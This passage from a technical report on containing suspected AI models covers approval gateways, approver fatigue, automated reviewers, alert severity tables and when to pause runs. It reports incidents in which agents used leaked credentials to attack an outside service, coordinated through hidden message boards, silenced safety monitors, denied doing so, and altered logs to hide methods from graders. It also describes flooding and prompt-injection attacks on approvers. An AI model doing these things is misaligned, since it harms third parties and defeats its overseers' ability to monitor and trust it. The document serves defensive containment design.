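If nobody answers before the deadline, the gateway refuses and closes the request. It should do the same if the audit log or the rules are unavailable. In Tallam's design, an action proceeds only if every control that applies to it returns an approval. If the gateway allowed requests by default, a run could gain access just by asking overnight or during an outage. Refusing means some harmless runs will sit idle overnight, which is tolerable if the harness saves their work.

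The gateway should cap total activity as well as check each request, because forty approved one-megabyte uploads send as much data as a single forty-megabyte upload that an approver would have refused. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway counts a user's actions over a ten-minute window. After five actions other than reads, or $200 in payments, it requires a fresh approval that no standing permission can satisfy. A containment gateway would count data sent, destinations reached and credentials issued, over days as well as minutes. It should add these up across all the runs in a project, because OpenAI's agents passed messages to one another. Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, such as access to a sensitive store and permission to upload, so the approver's page should list every permit the project still holds.

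A run might also send so many requests that one gets through. The same gateway allows one pending request per session and three per user, and locks out a requester after three refusals. With a simulated approver, these limits cut the success rate of flooding from 100% to between 45% and 60%. Flooding still succeeds often enough that a lockout should be treated as a warning sign and alert a responder.

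### Designs with test results and designs without

Most of the evidence for tying approvals to exact actions comes from Kodathala and colleagues, who ran 27,108 scripted trials. When an approval covered a whole run or session, the scripts succeeded every time at changing the arguments after approval, reusing a spent approval or extending a permission to a new recipient. All of these attempts failed against the full design, even though the simulated approver read only the main fields and sometimes missed small differences. Kodathala and colleagues call this result expected, because the design removes the option.

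Their tests of the approver's page are more informative. They replayed 609 attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions try to redirect an agent, and had the agent describe its action falsely. This time the simulated approver compared what it saw with the task. The attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the approver saw the agent's description, and 3% of the time when the gateway wrote the page from the actual call. The attacks that still succeeded all used actions that the rules allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page, so better approvals could not have stopped them.

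The gateway's page did not help a simulated approver who believed the agent's words until the researchers removed the agent's explanation from it, which cut the attacks' success rate from 54% to 5%. The explanation did not cause this problem when 15 current AI models acted as approvers. They caught 98% of attacks when shown the gateway's page and 30% when shown the agent's description, though they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test material contained placeholder text. A containment gate should still leave a suspected model's explanation off the page or place it behind a click, because nobody knows which kind of approver a tired person resembles. No people took part in these experiments, and the attackers were scripts and replays rather than a capable model looking for its own way through the gate.

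The researchers also checked their design with Tamarin, a program that searches a protocol for possible attacks. Their proof that a human approved each executed action rests on three assumptions: approvers decide from the trusted part of the page, only the rightful person can register a device, and the page shows the same action that the device signs. When the researchers dropped any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. *Agenra* gives a narrower proof that each protected action uses up one matching permit and that no permit can be used twice.

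Existing software falls well short of these designs. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes, the software that developers use to run agents. For eight approval mechanisms, they could measure whether another party could change an action after approval. Four allowed this, three resisted it, and one partly resisted it. None of the seven mechanisms they tested for flooding limited the number of requests. A laboratory that builds its containment environment on a standard runtime should therefore treat the built-in approval prompt as a convenience and put its own gateway behind it.

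The broader designs have less evidence behind them. Tallam measured the core of the decision software, which took a few millionths of a second per decision, but left a test with live agents to later work. The register in *AGENTSAFE*, Huang and Zhou's order of checks and Podala Narasimha's gateway are proposals. NIST's controls are well established, but NIST wrote them for information systems in general. NIST (2026) plans a volume on AI agents as part of a series it expects to complete in 2027.

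### Choosing between approval, review and a halt

Prior approval is slow and uses up people's attention, so it should not cover everything. Zhou and colleagues list it alongside two other patterns, reviewing actions later and halting on a risk signal. Which one to use depends mainly on whether staff could undo the harm and how quickly it would build up.

| Pattern | Level of harm it suits | Example | Where it fails |
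|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the action | Serious, irreversible or affecting outsiders | Sending a form to a real website | Approvers face too many requests |
| Review after the action | Minor and easy to undo | Edits to files in the run's own sandbox | The effects spread before anyone looks |
| Halt on a risk signal | Moderate, and building up over many small steps | Repeated queries to an internal database | The software misses the signal, or one step does all the damage |

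A simple monitor can be enough to halt a run. Podala Narasimha proposes a circuit breaker that stops an agent and calls a person after repeated refusals or repeated failed attempts to repair the same thing. Counts like these work even if the model's reasoning is misleading. High-risk runs should combine these patterns: a person approves live access, a monitor can halt the run while it uses that access, and someone reviews the results before the next request.

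Designers can also change an action so that a less demanding approval pattern is enough. Podala Narasimha recommends giving agents a "propose" version of every tool that changes something. The agent drafts the form or the software change, and a staff member submits it. Drafting then needs only a later review, and the model can no longer take the irreversible step itself.

### Emergency access for responders

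Responders need emergency access when limiting the damage requires access they don't normally have. For example, a responder may have to enter a shared service at night, when no approver is available, to cancel a credential that a run is misusing. Responders don't need emergency access to stop a run, because they can do that without asking anyone. Emergency access is for people only. If a run will lose a week's work unless it gets a connection, the loss is an inconvenience, and the run's request should go through the ordinary gate.

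In an earlier revision of its catalogue, as reproduced by Tenable, NIST said that organisations do not require dual authorisation when public or environmental safety demands an immediate response. NIST now asks them to consider the risk of requiring it in such cases, so an organisation has to decide beforehand which emergencies justify a bypass. The catalogue also includes controls for automated management of temporary and emergency accounts and for audited overrides of access rules.

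One workable arrangement is an emergency account that staff create in advance and keep locked. It can isolate machines, cancel credentials and copy records, but it cannot widen any run's access, change the gateway's rules or delete from the audit log. Opening the account notifies the approver, the security lead and the log keeper immediately. The responder writes down why they opened it within an hour, and the account closes automatically after a few hours. By the end of the next working day, someone who took no part in the response checks whether the bypass was necessary, what the responder did and whether anything is still open. Staff then replace the credentials. These time limits are illustrative, but the gateway can enforce whichever limits an organisation chooses by refusing the project new permits until the review is complete.

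A model that cannot open the gate might still cause an alarm that leads a person to open it. Before using the account, the responder should confirm the problem from a source the run cannot write to, such as network records kept on another machine. The team should also rehearse. In a commentary for SC Media, Ziv Karliner, head of the security company Pillar Security, argues that an agent should get no further autonomy until its operators have shown that they can shut it down and cancel its credentials.

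## Giving the approver the time, evidence and authority to refuse

Even a gate that the model cannot open stops nothing if the approver says yes to every request. Most of the evidence on how people answer such requests comes from coding agents, which may ask their users for permission dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, and an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so these rates alone don't prove that people have stopped reading. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, but people clearly can refuse an agent when the question seems worth their attention.

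### Why people approve requests they should refuse

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People in the field call this decline approval fatigue, meaning that repeated requests wear down attention until approving becomes a habit.

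The study has weaknesses. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake had no consequences for them, and those who reached 50 prompts may simply have been the fastest clickers. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing these prompts with an automated check. Still, the decline fits older research on repeated warnings. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that people notice such warnings less over time.

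Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they have partly replaced approving actions with watching the agent.

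People also approve bad requests when they lack context. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action approved 40.3% of those that went beyond the task. The prompts described each action accurately and in plain language, but did not show it alongside the task. Of 34 participants, 30 approved an unrequested call to the airport, and 12 let the assistant read recent bank transactions. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

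People who are careful in one part of their work aren't necessarily careful in another. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, and of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some kinds of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. Knowing about incidents is unlikely to be the cause, since heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but warning people about incidents probably won't fix the problem.

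Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation instead of checking it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks missed. Participants were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 on the tasks where they failed, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

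Pressure to finish makes all this worse. The same researchers interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools and heard that people in a hurry put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had done it. An approver in a containment environment may face similar pressure from a waiting colleague, an idle run and a deadline for the results.

### Time and authority

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the approver's attention as a budget and compares two hypothetical guards, one that sends a person five requests a day and another that sends five hundred. Five hundred requests in an eight-hour day leave less than a minute for each. A team should start with the time a proper review takes and use it to calculate how many requests it can accept. If a review takes ten minutes and an approver can concentrate on reviews for four hours a day, the limit is 24 requests a day. Requests above the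 limit wait until the next day or expire as refusals.

A team that keeps hitting its limit has probably drawn the boundary in the wrong place. OpenAI advises users whose mundane actions often need review to fix the boundary first. In a containment environment, that could mean adding commonly requested packages to the fixed library. The change has to be narrow, though. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff had allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything. The requester can also combine requests, such as asking for three named packages at once, each with its own hash. The approver then makes fewer, larger decisions, which is more like reviewing the plans that Claude Code's users do reject.

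Authority matters as much as time, although none of these experiments tested it. The approver should not report to the person whose run is waiting, and nobody should judge the approver by how many runs finish. Approval should require a written explanation, while a refusal should need only one line. If a manager disagrees with a refusal, the requester can submit a new request with new evidence to a different approver. That approver should see the earlier refusal and its reason. Otherwise, a requester could keep trying approvers until one agrees.

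The approver also needs options beyond yes and no. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends distinguishing between refusing one action and ruling out the whole approach. If the approver can refuse only the single action, a run that is denied a package from one site can request it from another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Amazon's agent service lets a person change an action's parameters before it executes. At a containment gate, any such change would create a new request with a new hash. The approver should also be able to answer "I need more information", which should leave the run paused.

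### What the approver should see

The evidence sheet is the page the approver uses to decide. The sheet below uses invented details to continue the example of run 212, which requested a package that the fixed library lacks.

| Question | Answer for run 212 | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly would happen? | The gateway fetches "tablereader", version 2.1, from the public index and places it in the run's sandbox | The call that the gateway saved |
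| What did the task ask for? | The full wording of the task, which is to summarise a sales file | The requester's original instructions |
| What could the action reach? | One public site, for one download; the package's code then runs in the sandbox | The list from the boundary check |
| Can staff undo it? | They can delete the package but cannot recall the outgoing request | The same list |
| What did the run do just before? | It tried two other packages and then the network settings; a monitor raised one alert | The gateway's history and the monitor |
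| Is there a safer alternative? | Staff could download and scan the package, then add it to the library | The requester, with the approver checking |
| Who loses if it goes wrong? | The project, if the package corrupts the results; outsiders, if its code finds a way out | The requester and the security lead |

In this case a safer alternative exists, so the approver should refuse the live fetch and ask a responder why the run tried the network settings.

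The approver should see the exact wording of the task, because people and software both mistake a related instruction for permission. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its automated check had let through, it found that the check had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, a user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. An approver who can see the exact words can ask whether they cover the action, which is a narrower question than whether the action might help.

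Sometimes nobody knows whether an action can be reversed or what its consequences would be. The entry on the sheet should then be "unknown", and the approver should refuse any request that would have effects outside the organisation until someone finds out. The sheet should fit on one page, since an approver with ten minutes won't read a full transcript.

These answers should not include the model's own justification. Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from its automated check so that the agent can't cause a bad decision by, for instance, claiming that the user had implicitly agreed earlier. Including the agent's messages and tool results made the check perform worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Kodathala and colleagues found the same weakness in a simulated approver who believed the agent's words. The Singapore Consensus also cites Google DeepMind's work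 on anticipated attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to exploit reviewers' automation bias.

If approvers can open the model's justification at all, they should be able to do so only after recording a first answer, and it should carry a label such as "Written by the model under test; nobody has verified this". If the stated reason doesn't match the action, the approver has grounds to refuse the request and tell a responder. A request supported only by the model's explanation is incomplete, and the gateway should return it to the requester.

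### What a second approver adds

Requiring two approvals for the most dangerous actions helps much less if the second approver tends to follow the first. Suppose the first wrongly approves 20% of bad requests. If the second makes the same mistake equally often and independently, both approve 20% of 20%, or 4%. If the second instead approves 90% of the bad requests that the first approved, both approve 90% of 20%, or 18%.

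| First approver passes | Of those, the second passes | Both pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of bad requests | 20% (independent) | 4% |
| 20% of bad requests | 90% (follows the first) | 18% |
| 86.4% of bad requests | 86.4% (independent) | 75% |

The last row uses the error rate of Anthropic's testers. At that rate, two inattentive approvers working independently would still let three-quarters of the dangerous commands through, so adding a second approver cannot fix a gate that receives too many requests.

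Full independence is also hard to achieve. In Anthropic's study, the automated check missed 116 of the dangerous commands. The testers, who had not seen the check's answers, refused only 6 of those 116, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the commands. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some requests are difficult for every reviewer, so the two together catch less than the simple multiplication implies.

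The second approver should not know what the first decided, or whether the first has answered. The gateway collects both answers before revealing either, and a split counts as a refusal. The two people should come from different teams and should not discuss the request beforehand. They should also check different things, because if both rely on the same mistaken entry in the sheet, they will make the same mistake even without speaking to each other. One might compare the request with the task and ask the requester about alternatives, while the other examines the run's history and the list of what the action could reach.

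If two people must approve each request and each independently refuses 5% of harmless ones, together they refuse almost 10%. Every request also takes up two people's time. These drawbacks are tolerable for requests for live internet access but too great for requests to install routine packages.

### Letting an AI reviewer go first

An AI reviewer doesn't tire. In Anthropic's study, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, however long the session had lasted. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reviewing model refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped and approved 99.1% of the real requests in a sample of the company's own use.

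OpenAI later ran this reviewer on transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. In what the company calls preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. This result is directly relevant to containment because the agents were actually attacking outside systems. But OpenAI ran the tests itself and did not publish the number of transcripts or the share of harmless actions flagged. The agents also had no reviewer during the incident. If they had known of one, they might have phrased their requests differently or looked for ways to act without making a request.

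Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. They say the reviewer should not count as protection against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions. A scheming model could submit a request that looks harmless or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions. Anthropic's check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

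Filtering also does not automatically make the human approver stricter. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model allowed 8 of the 18 actions and sent the other 10 to the participants, including all 7 that went beyond the task. Although most of the actions these participants saw deserved refusal, they approved those 7 actions 46.1% of the time, compared with 40.3% for the group that ruled on every action. The difference may be due to chance.

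An automated reviewer's authority to approve or refuse requests matters more than its accuracy. Suppose it receives 1,000 requests, 10 of them bad, and flags 9 of the bad ones and 10 harmless ones. If it approves everything it does not flag, a person sees only the 19 flagged requests, but one bad request goes through without a human decision. If it can refuse requests but not approve them, a person decides on everything that goes through, but has to find the one bad request among the remaining 981.

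A suspected model still requires the second arrangement, which works only if there are few requests, so the team should reduce their number at the boundary before installing the AI reviewer. Approvers may also take a request's arrival as a sign that the AI reviewer found it safe, which is automation bias again. The team should tell them how often the reviewer misses bad requests, and should have someone check a sample of its refusals so that it doesn't block harmless work unnoticed.

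### Measuring whether the gate works

A gate's refusal rate alone does not measure how well it catches bad requests. OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests and Claude Code's users approve 97%, but on bad requests, OpenAI's reviewer refused about nine in ten while Anthropic's testers refused about one in seven. The comparison is rough because the test cases differed, but it is enough to rule out approval rates as a measure of quality. Changes in the rate are more useful. If an approver refuses fewer requests late in the day or when the queue is long, fatigue is a likely reason.

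Decision time has a similar use. An approval that arrives faster than anyone could read the evidence sheet is a fault, and the gateway can return it automatically. A slow approval is weaker evidence of careful review, since the approver may have been doing something else. Counting clicks would not help either, because in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who caught a defect spent more of their time without typing than those who missed it. Comparing approvers with their own usual pace is better than comparing them with one another.

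Approvers' own assessments of how well they are doing are unreliable. The participants in that study were confident when they were wrong. Yan's participants reported high control under every design, including the one in which they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions.

The most direct test of an approver is a planted request that they ought to refuse. A security lead writes the request, and the gateway presents it like any other but never executes it, even if the approver accepts it. Approvers should know that planted requests exist but not when they will come. Some should be obviously dangerous, as in Anthropic's study, and others should differ from a legitimate request in one detail, such as the version of a package. If an AI reviews requests before the approver does, most planted requests should skip that step so that they test the person. The team also needs some harmless test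 requests, because otherwise an approver who refuses everything would get a perfect score.

An approver who refuses 20 out of 20 planted requests could still have a true error rate of almost 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To bring that upper limit below 5%, an approver must refuse 59 in a row. Most teams will have to pool results across approvers and months, and should treat a single month's perfect score as weak evidence. Where two people review each request, both should receive the same planted ones. If the second reviewer approves a much larger share of the planted requests that the first approved than of planted requests overall, the two reviews aren't independent.

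Planted requests may also keep approvers alert, though perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Feedback may have a longer effect. Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results, although practice could explain some of the improvement. Planted requests should therefore be frequent and irregular, and approvers should learn the correct answer to each one immediately.

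Trębacz and colleagues also track how often requests arise, how much delay review adds and how often users override the reviewer. A containment team should add the number of requests that expire unanswered, to tell whether refusals come from judgement or a shortage of staff. If approvers start approving planted requests, the team should first lower the daily limit and suspend live internet access until the results improve. It should not punish the individual approver, because that would teach the others to refuse everything.

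## Writing the criteria that send a case to a human

Approvers never see conduct that involves no request, so a monitor or a colleague has to notice it and call someone who can stop the run. A team should write the criteria for that call before the first run, because a responder who gets a strange alert at night has no time to work out a policy.

### Six signs and their innocent causes

OpenAI is developing triggers graded by severity. Its examples are attempts to bypass a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and attempts to bypass a third party's security controls. The incidents of 2026 suggest three more triggers: use of credentials that nobody issued to the run, interference with monitoring or scoring, and reasoning that states an intention to go out of scope.

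An attempt to cross the boundary can be a sign that the agent is trying to get around its limits. The firewall and the gateway record these attempts regardless of what the model's reasoning contains. Many are harmless, since installers try backup addresses when the first one fails and ordinary programs look for updates. After a refusal, an ordinary program usually repeats the same call, whereas an agent that is trying to get through changes it. LLMBase reports that OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents caught some of them encoding or disguising commands to get past security restrictions.

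A broken task is another common cause of boundary attempts. In the Hugging Face incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board came from a set of 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The alert should therefore show the responder whether the task has a known solution. The responder should not let the run continue just because a broken task may explain the attempt.

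A run that uses a credential nobody issued to it is acting with someone else's authority. In July, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they allowed changes to the site, and posted them where other agents could use them. The gateway can detect unissued credentials by comparing the credential on each call with the list of those issued to the run. Services that the run can reach without going through the gateway need the same check. The use may be innocent, since cyber exercises often hide passwords for the model to find, so the task's designer should list those passwords beforehand.

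Staff can also plant decoy credentials that open nothing and raise an alert when someone tries them. Because a decoy has no legitimate use, such an alert is rarely false. The security company Rapid7 recommends watching for an earlier step, when a job unexpectedly accesses secret stores, internal services or the settings where software keeps its passwords. Ordinary programs read their settings all the time, so alerts about this kind of access should wait for review during working hours.

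Runs that should be separate can pool what they learn if they make contact. This contact often starts unintentionally. OpenAI found that an agent would leave a note in a shared service as a memory aid or to test the service, and agents that read the note sometimes inferred that others were present. A monitor can look for anything in a shared service that one run wrote and another read. Scanning file contents is not enough, because in July the agents kept their messages elsewhere in the package service.

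A reply from one agent to another should count as more serious than a note, because it can lead the other agent to do something it had held back from doing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that held back from running code on Hugging Face's system because its task did not cover it. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead.

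Contact with an outside system that the access level doesn't cover means the boundary has failed or someone set it up wrongly. The model may have done nothing to cause it. Whether it did matters for the investigation but hardly changes the urgency, since people outside are already exposed. The best evidence comes from network records kept outside the sandbox, because a model's reasoning can describe the real internet as a simulation, as Mythos 5's did. Those records should include name lookups as well as connections. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September a model in training used a fault in the lookup system to reach the live internet. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

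Interference with monitoring can stop every other criterion from sending a case to a human. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two cases from ordinary engineering work. In one, a researcher asked an agent built on GPT-6.1 Sol to gather feedback from a Slack channel without posting anything there. When the monitor stalled, the agent decided that the ban on posting didn't cover safety alerts, then reversed itself and ordered them suppressed. A helper agent emptied the alert recipient lists, so no human heard about the findings that the monitor kept recording.

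In the other case, a GPT-6 Astra agent was copying part of a system from a reference version. It told its helper to keep monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code, and both then took this as permission to remove the monitor. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, Astra said it had not. Both cases may have begun with a misread instruction, but that would not explain the denial. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet.

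A monitor that is switched off raises no alerts, so a separate system has to check that each monitor is working. It can send a test alert through each one every few minutes and confirm that the alert reaches a person. It should also compare the running workloads with the monitored ones, because OpenAI has seen several agents launch new deployments without monitoring while the agents themselves were still monitored.

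Interference with scoring is more often cheating. OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their own outputs and message logs to hide from an automatic grader how they had got the answer. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors use, and it found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. Tampering with a grader can therefore rank below silencing a monitor, unless the model has to leave its sandbox to do it.

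Reasoning that states an intention to go out of scope can show that the model knew what it was doing. One agent in OpenAI's account noted that it was attacking a third party with a leaked token, which was "arguably unauthorized", and continued because it wanted the solution. But models also consider bad ideas and drop them. Other agents that found the same message board called the activity unethical and left. A monitor that searched for words such as "unauthorized" would flag both the agents that continued and those that left, so the criterion should consider both what the model states and what it does next. A monitor needs access to the chain of thought to see these statements.

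### An illustrative severity table

The table below sorts these signs into four severity levels. Its last column shows which parts come from published practice and which are only illustrations that each team should adapt.

| Severity | Signs | Who is told | Time limit | Action | If nobody answers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note | One failed call to a closed route; reasoning that considers an out-of-scope step and rejects it | The requester and the responder, in a daily list | Next working day | The run continues | The project gets no new permits | Illustrative |
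| Review | Changed attempts after a refusal; an unexpected read of a secret store; a note that another run could read; tampering with a grader inside the sandbox | The responder on duty | Two hours | The gateway suspends the run's permits | The harness pauses the run | Illustrative |
| Urgent | Use of a credential not issued to the run; a reply to another run; a stated plan to leave scope, followed by a step towards it | The responder and a security lead, by page | 30 minutes | The harness pauses the run at once | The run stays paused | Illustrative |
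| Critical | Contact with an outside system beyond the access level; a silenced monitor; administrator rights over a shared service | The responder, security lead and research lead, by page at any hour | 30 minutes to show that the alert is false | The monitor blocks the action and the harness pauses every run in the project | All runs stay paused and the gateway cancels their credentials | OpenAI: the page at any hour and the 30 minutes. Anthropic: blocking first. Illustrative: the rest |

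Multiple signs from the same run should together raise the severity of its case. Three notes about one run in a day might count as a review, and a single note should count as one immediately if the run has already ignored a refusal. In the table, a false report to the user also raises any case by one severity level, because it makes the run's own account useless to the responder.

The default action when no reviewer answers becomes stricter as severity rises, because harm usually develops faster than staff can respond. Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, told Axios in *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) that security leaders should be able to say whether they can spot an AI in their network and shut it down fast. A team can't really say it can do this if it can shut down a run only when a particular person is awake.

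### Published rules and recent changes

Under rules OpenAI published in August 2026, its monitors connect to a system meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts, such as those for violating a critical security boundary, page staff around the clock, who may end the experiment. If they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on software that would terminate an evaluation if nobody answers the page within a short period.

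Most importantly, the rule requires a responder who is still unsure after half an hour to pause the run, even without proof that anything is wrong. Its weakness is that the run continues in the meantime. If notification and investigation each take the full 30 minutes, an hour passes between the alert and the pause. That is far too slow for a run that is about to submit a form to the police, but it would probably have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took just under 13 hours to get from running code in one place to administrator-level access across several clusters.

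Anthropic's classifier avoids that delay by ending the task before anyone investigates. The company also asks outside evaluators to run continuous monitors that flag a scope violation to a human and end the exercise. A false alarm then ends a run even if a responder could have dismissed it in two minutes. The UK AI Security Institute is also moving toward this approach. A shorter time limit for its responders would not have helped much in July, because the long delay came before the first alert.

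Google DeepMind's work on attacks through harmless-looking summaries suggests another rule, which is that a responder should never close an alert based on a summary the suspected model wrote. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports a simpler change on the victim's side, where high-severity signals now page a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

In late October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a new alert system with four automated layers before the human response. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the system begins with activation probes, small classifiers that look for patterns in a model's internal activity. A reviewing model then examines recent reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent reconstructs the events behind anything suspicious. For sensitive work, a fourth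 layer checks the transcript against network records before determining whether to alert a person.

The reviewing model checks frontier training runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. Because a turn can be long, OpenAI is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart, according to NDTV Profit. Until then, the wait for the next check is added to the two half-hours in the August rules.

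Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face activity through the new system, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI ran this replay itself, and nobody has published an independent check. The September case is better evidence of speed because it came from a live run, but it is a single case, and by then OpenAI knew what kind of behavior to look for.

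The monitoring cases show that paging people quickly doesn't help if the alert is given too low a severity rating. On OpenAI's scale, P0 is the highest severity and the only one that pages its security team immediately. Neither case received that rating, and neither run stopped automatically, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI has since given its reviewing model specific instructions to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a written safety case for the monitoring of each category of workload, and to terminate workloads that fall short. Those plans support giving a silenced monitor the highest severity rating on any scale, even if the likely cause is a misunderstanding.

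### How false alarms fill the queue

Real breaches are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a team carries out 100,000 runs, of which 10 involve a real breach. Its monitor catches 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other runs. It raises 9 genuine alerts and about 500 false ones (0.5% of 99,990). At ten minutes each, the 509 alerts take about 85 hours to review.

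Now suppose every alert goes through a second check before a person examines it. The check keeps 95% of the genuine alerts and 5% of the false ones.

| | Alerts for people | Genuine among them | Share genuine | Review time | Breaches missed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 509 | 9 | 1.8% | 85 hours | 1 |
| Monitor and second check | About 34 | 8.55 | 25% | 5.6 hours | 1.45 |

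The fractions are averages over many such batches. The second check removes more than 90% of the review work, but the team misses nearly 50% more breaches. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the reviewers' attention. With the monitor alone, a reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 98% of the time, and could easily slip into doing so. If a shorter queue makes reviewers even 6% more likely to recognise a genuine alert, they will recognise more breaches among the 34 alerts than among the 509. An improvement of that size seems likely, given how much approval fatigue can reduce attention.

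As with a second approver, the figures for the second check hold only if its errors are independent of the monitor's. For this reason, it makes sense that OpenAI uses network records in its last layer. A model that misdescribes its environment does not change the record of its connections by doing so.

A well-tuned system can have a false-alarm rate well below 0.5%. AINews reports that OpenAI's monitor for coding agents had reviewed tens of millions of trajectories, the records of what the agents did. LLMBase reports that about 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by staff. If the two figures cover the same period, no more than about one conversation in 10,000 raised such an alert. At that rate, 100,000 runs would produce about ten false alarms. But those were ordinary coding agents, and a low alert rate may also mean that the monitor misses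 misbehavior. A team that studies suspected models should expect and want more alerts.

Monitoring also takes computing power. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the added computing overhead at OpenAI at 20% during development. Running checks that need little computing power first reduces the overhead, but each layer that can discard a case may discard a genuine one. OpenAI sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that its probes do not flag, so it can estimate what the probes miss. A containment team should sample its discarded alerts in the same way.

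### When to pause

A responder with an unresolved alert has to choose between pausing the run and letting it continue. Let p be the probability that continuing leads to real harm, H the cost of that harm and C the cost of pausing. Continuing costs p × H on average. Pausing costs C whether or not the alert was genuine. Pausing is therefore cheaper when p × H is greater than C, which is the same as:

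p > C / H

If a pause costs $50,000 and the harm would cost $10 million, the threshold is 50,000 / 10,000,000, or 0.5%, so the responder should let the run continue only when more than 99.5% sure it will do no harm. OpenAI's demand for a conclusive finding is therefore less extreme than it may sound.

Under the rule, every alert from the monitor in the false-alarm example justifies a pause, since 1.8% of alerts are genuine and each genuine one is assumed to lead to the harm. The 509 pauses would cost about $25 million in total, against $90 million for the nine breaches. The second check improves on this by separating alerts that fall above the threshold from those that fall below it. The alerts it keeps are genuine 25% of the time, which clearly justifies a pause, while those it discards are genuine only about 0.09% of the time, which does not. The discarded alerts are still worth reading,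 because the expected harm behind each one is about $9,500, far more than the cost of ten minutes of a reviewer's time. The second check should therefore determine which runs are paused and which alerts staff read first, and staff should read the rest later if they can.

The formula's least reliable input is usually p. Nobody has a frequency for conduct that has never happened before, and no responder can tell a 0.3% chance from a 0.8% chance by reading a transcript. The cost of harm is also uncertain, and a few very expensive incidents can raise the average far above the typical cost. If one incident in a hundred cost $1 billion and the others cost $10 million each, the average would be about $20 million and the threshold would fall to 0.25%.

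The people who estimate the costs may also count the wrong ones. The project pays for the pause, while outsiders bear much of the harm from an incident. A project lead who counted only the $1 million that an incident would cost the project would not pause until the probability reached 5%. A higher threshold is justified, however, if the pause would come too late to prevent all of the harm. If it would prevent only half, the threshold rises from 0.5% to 1%.

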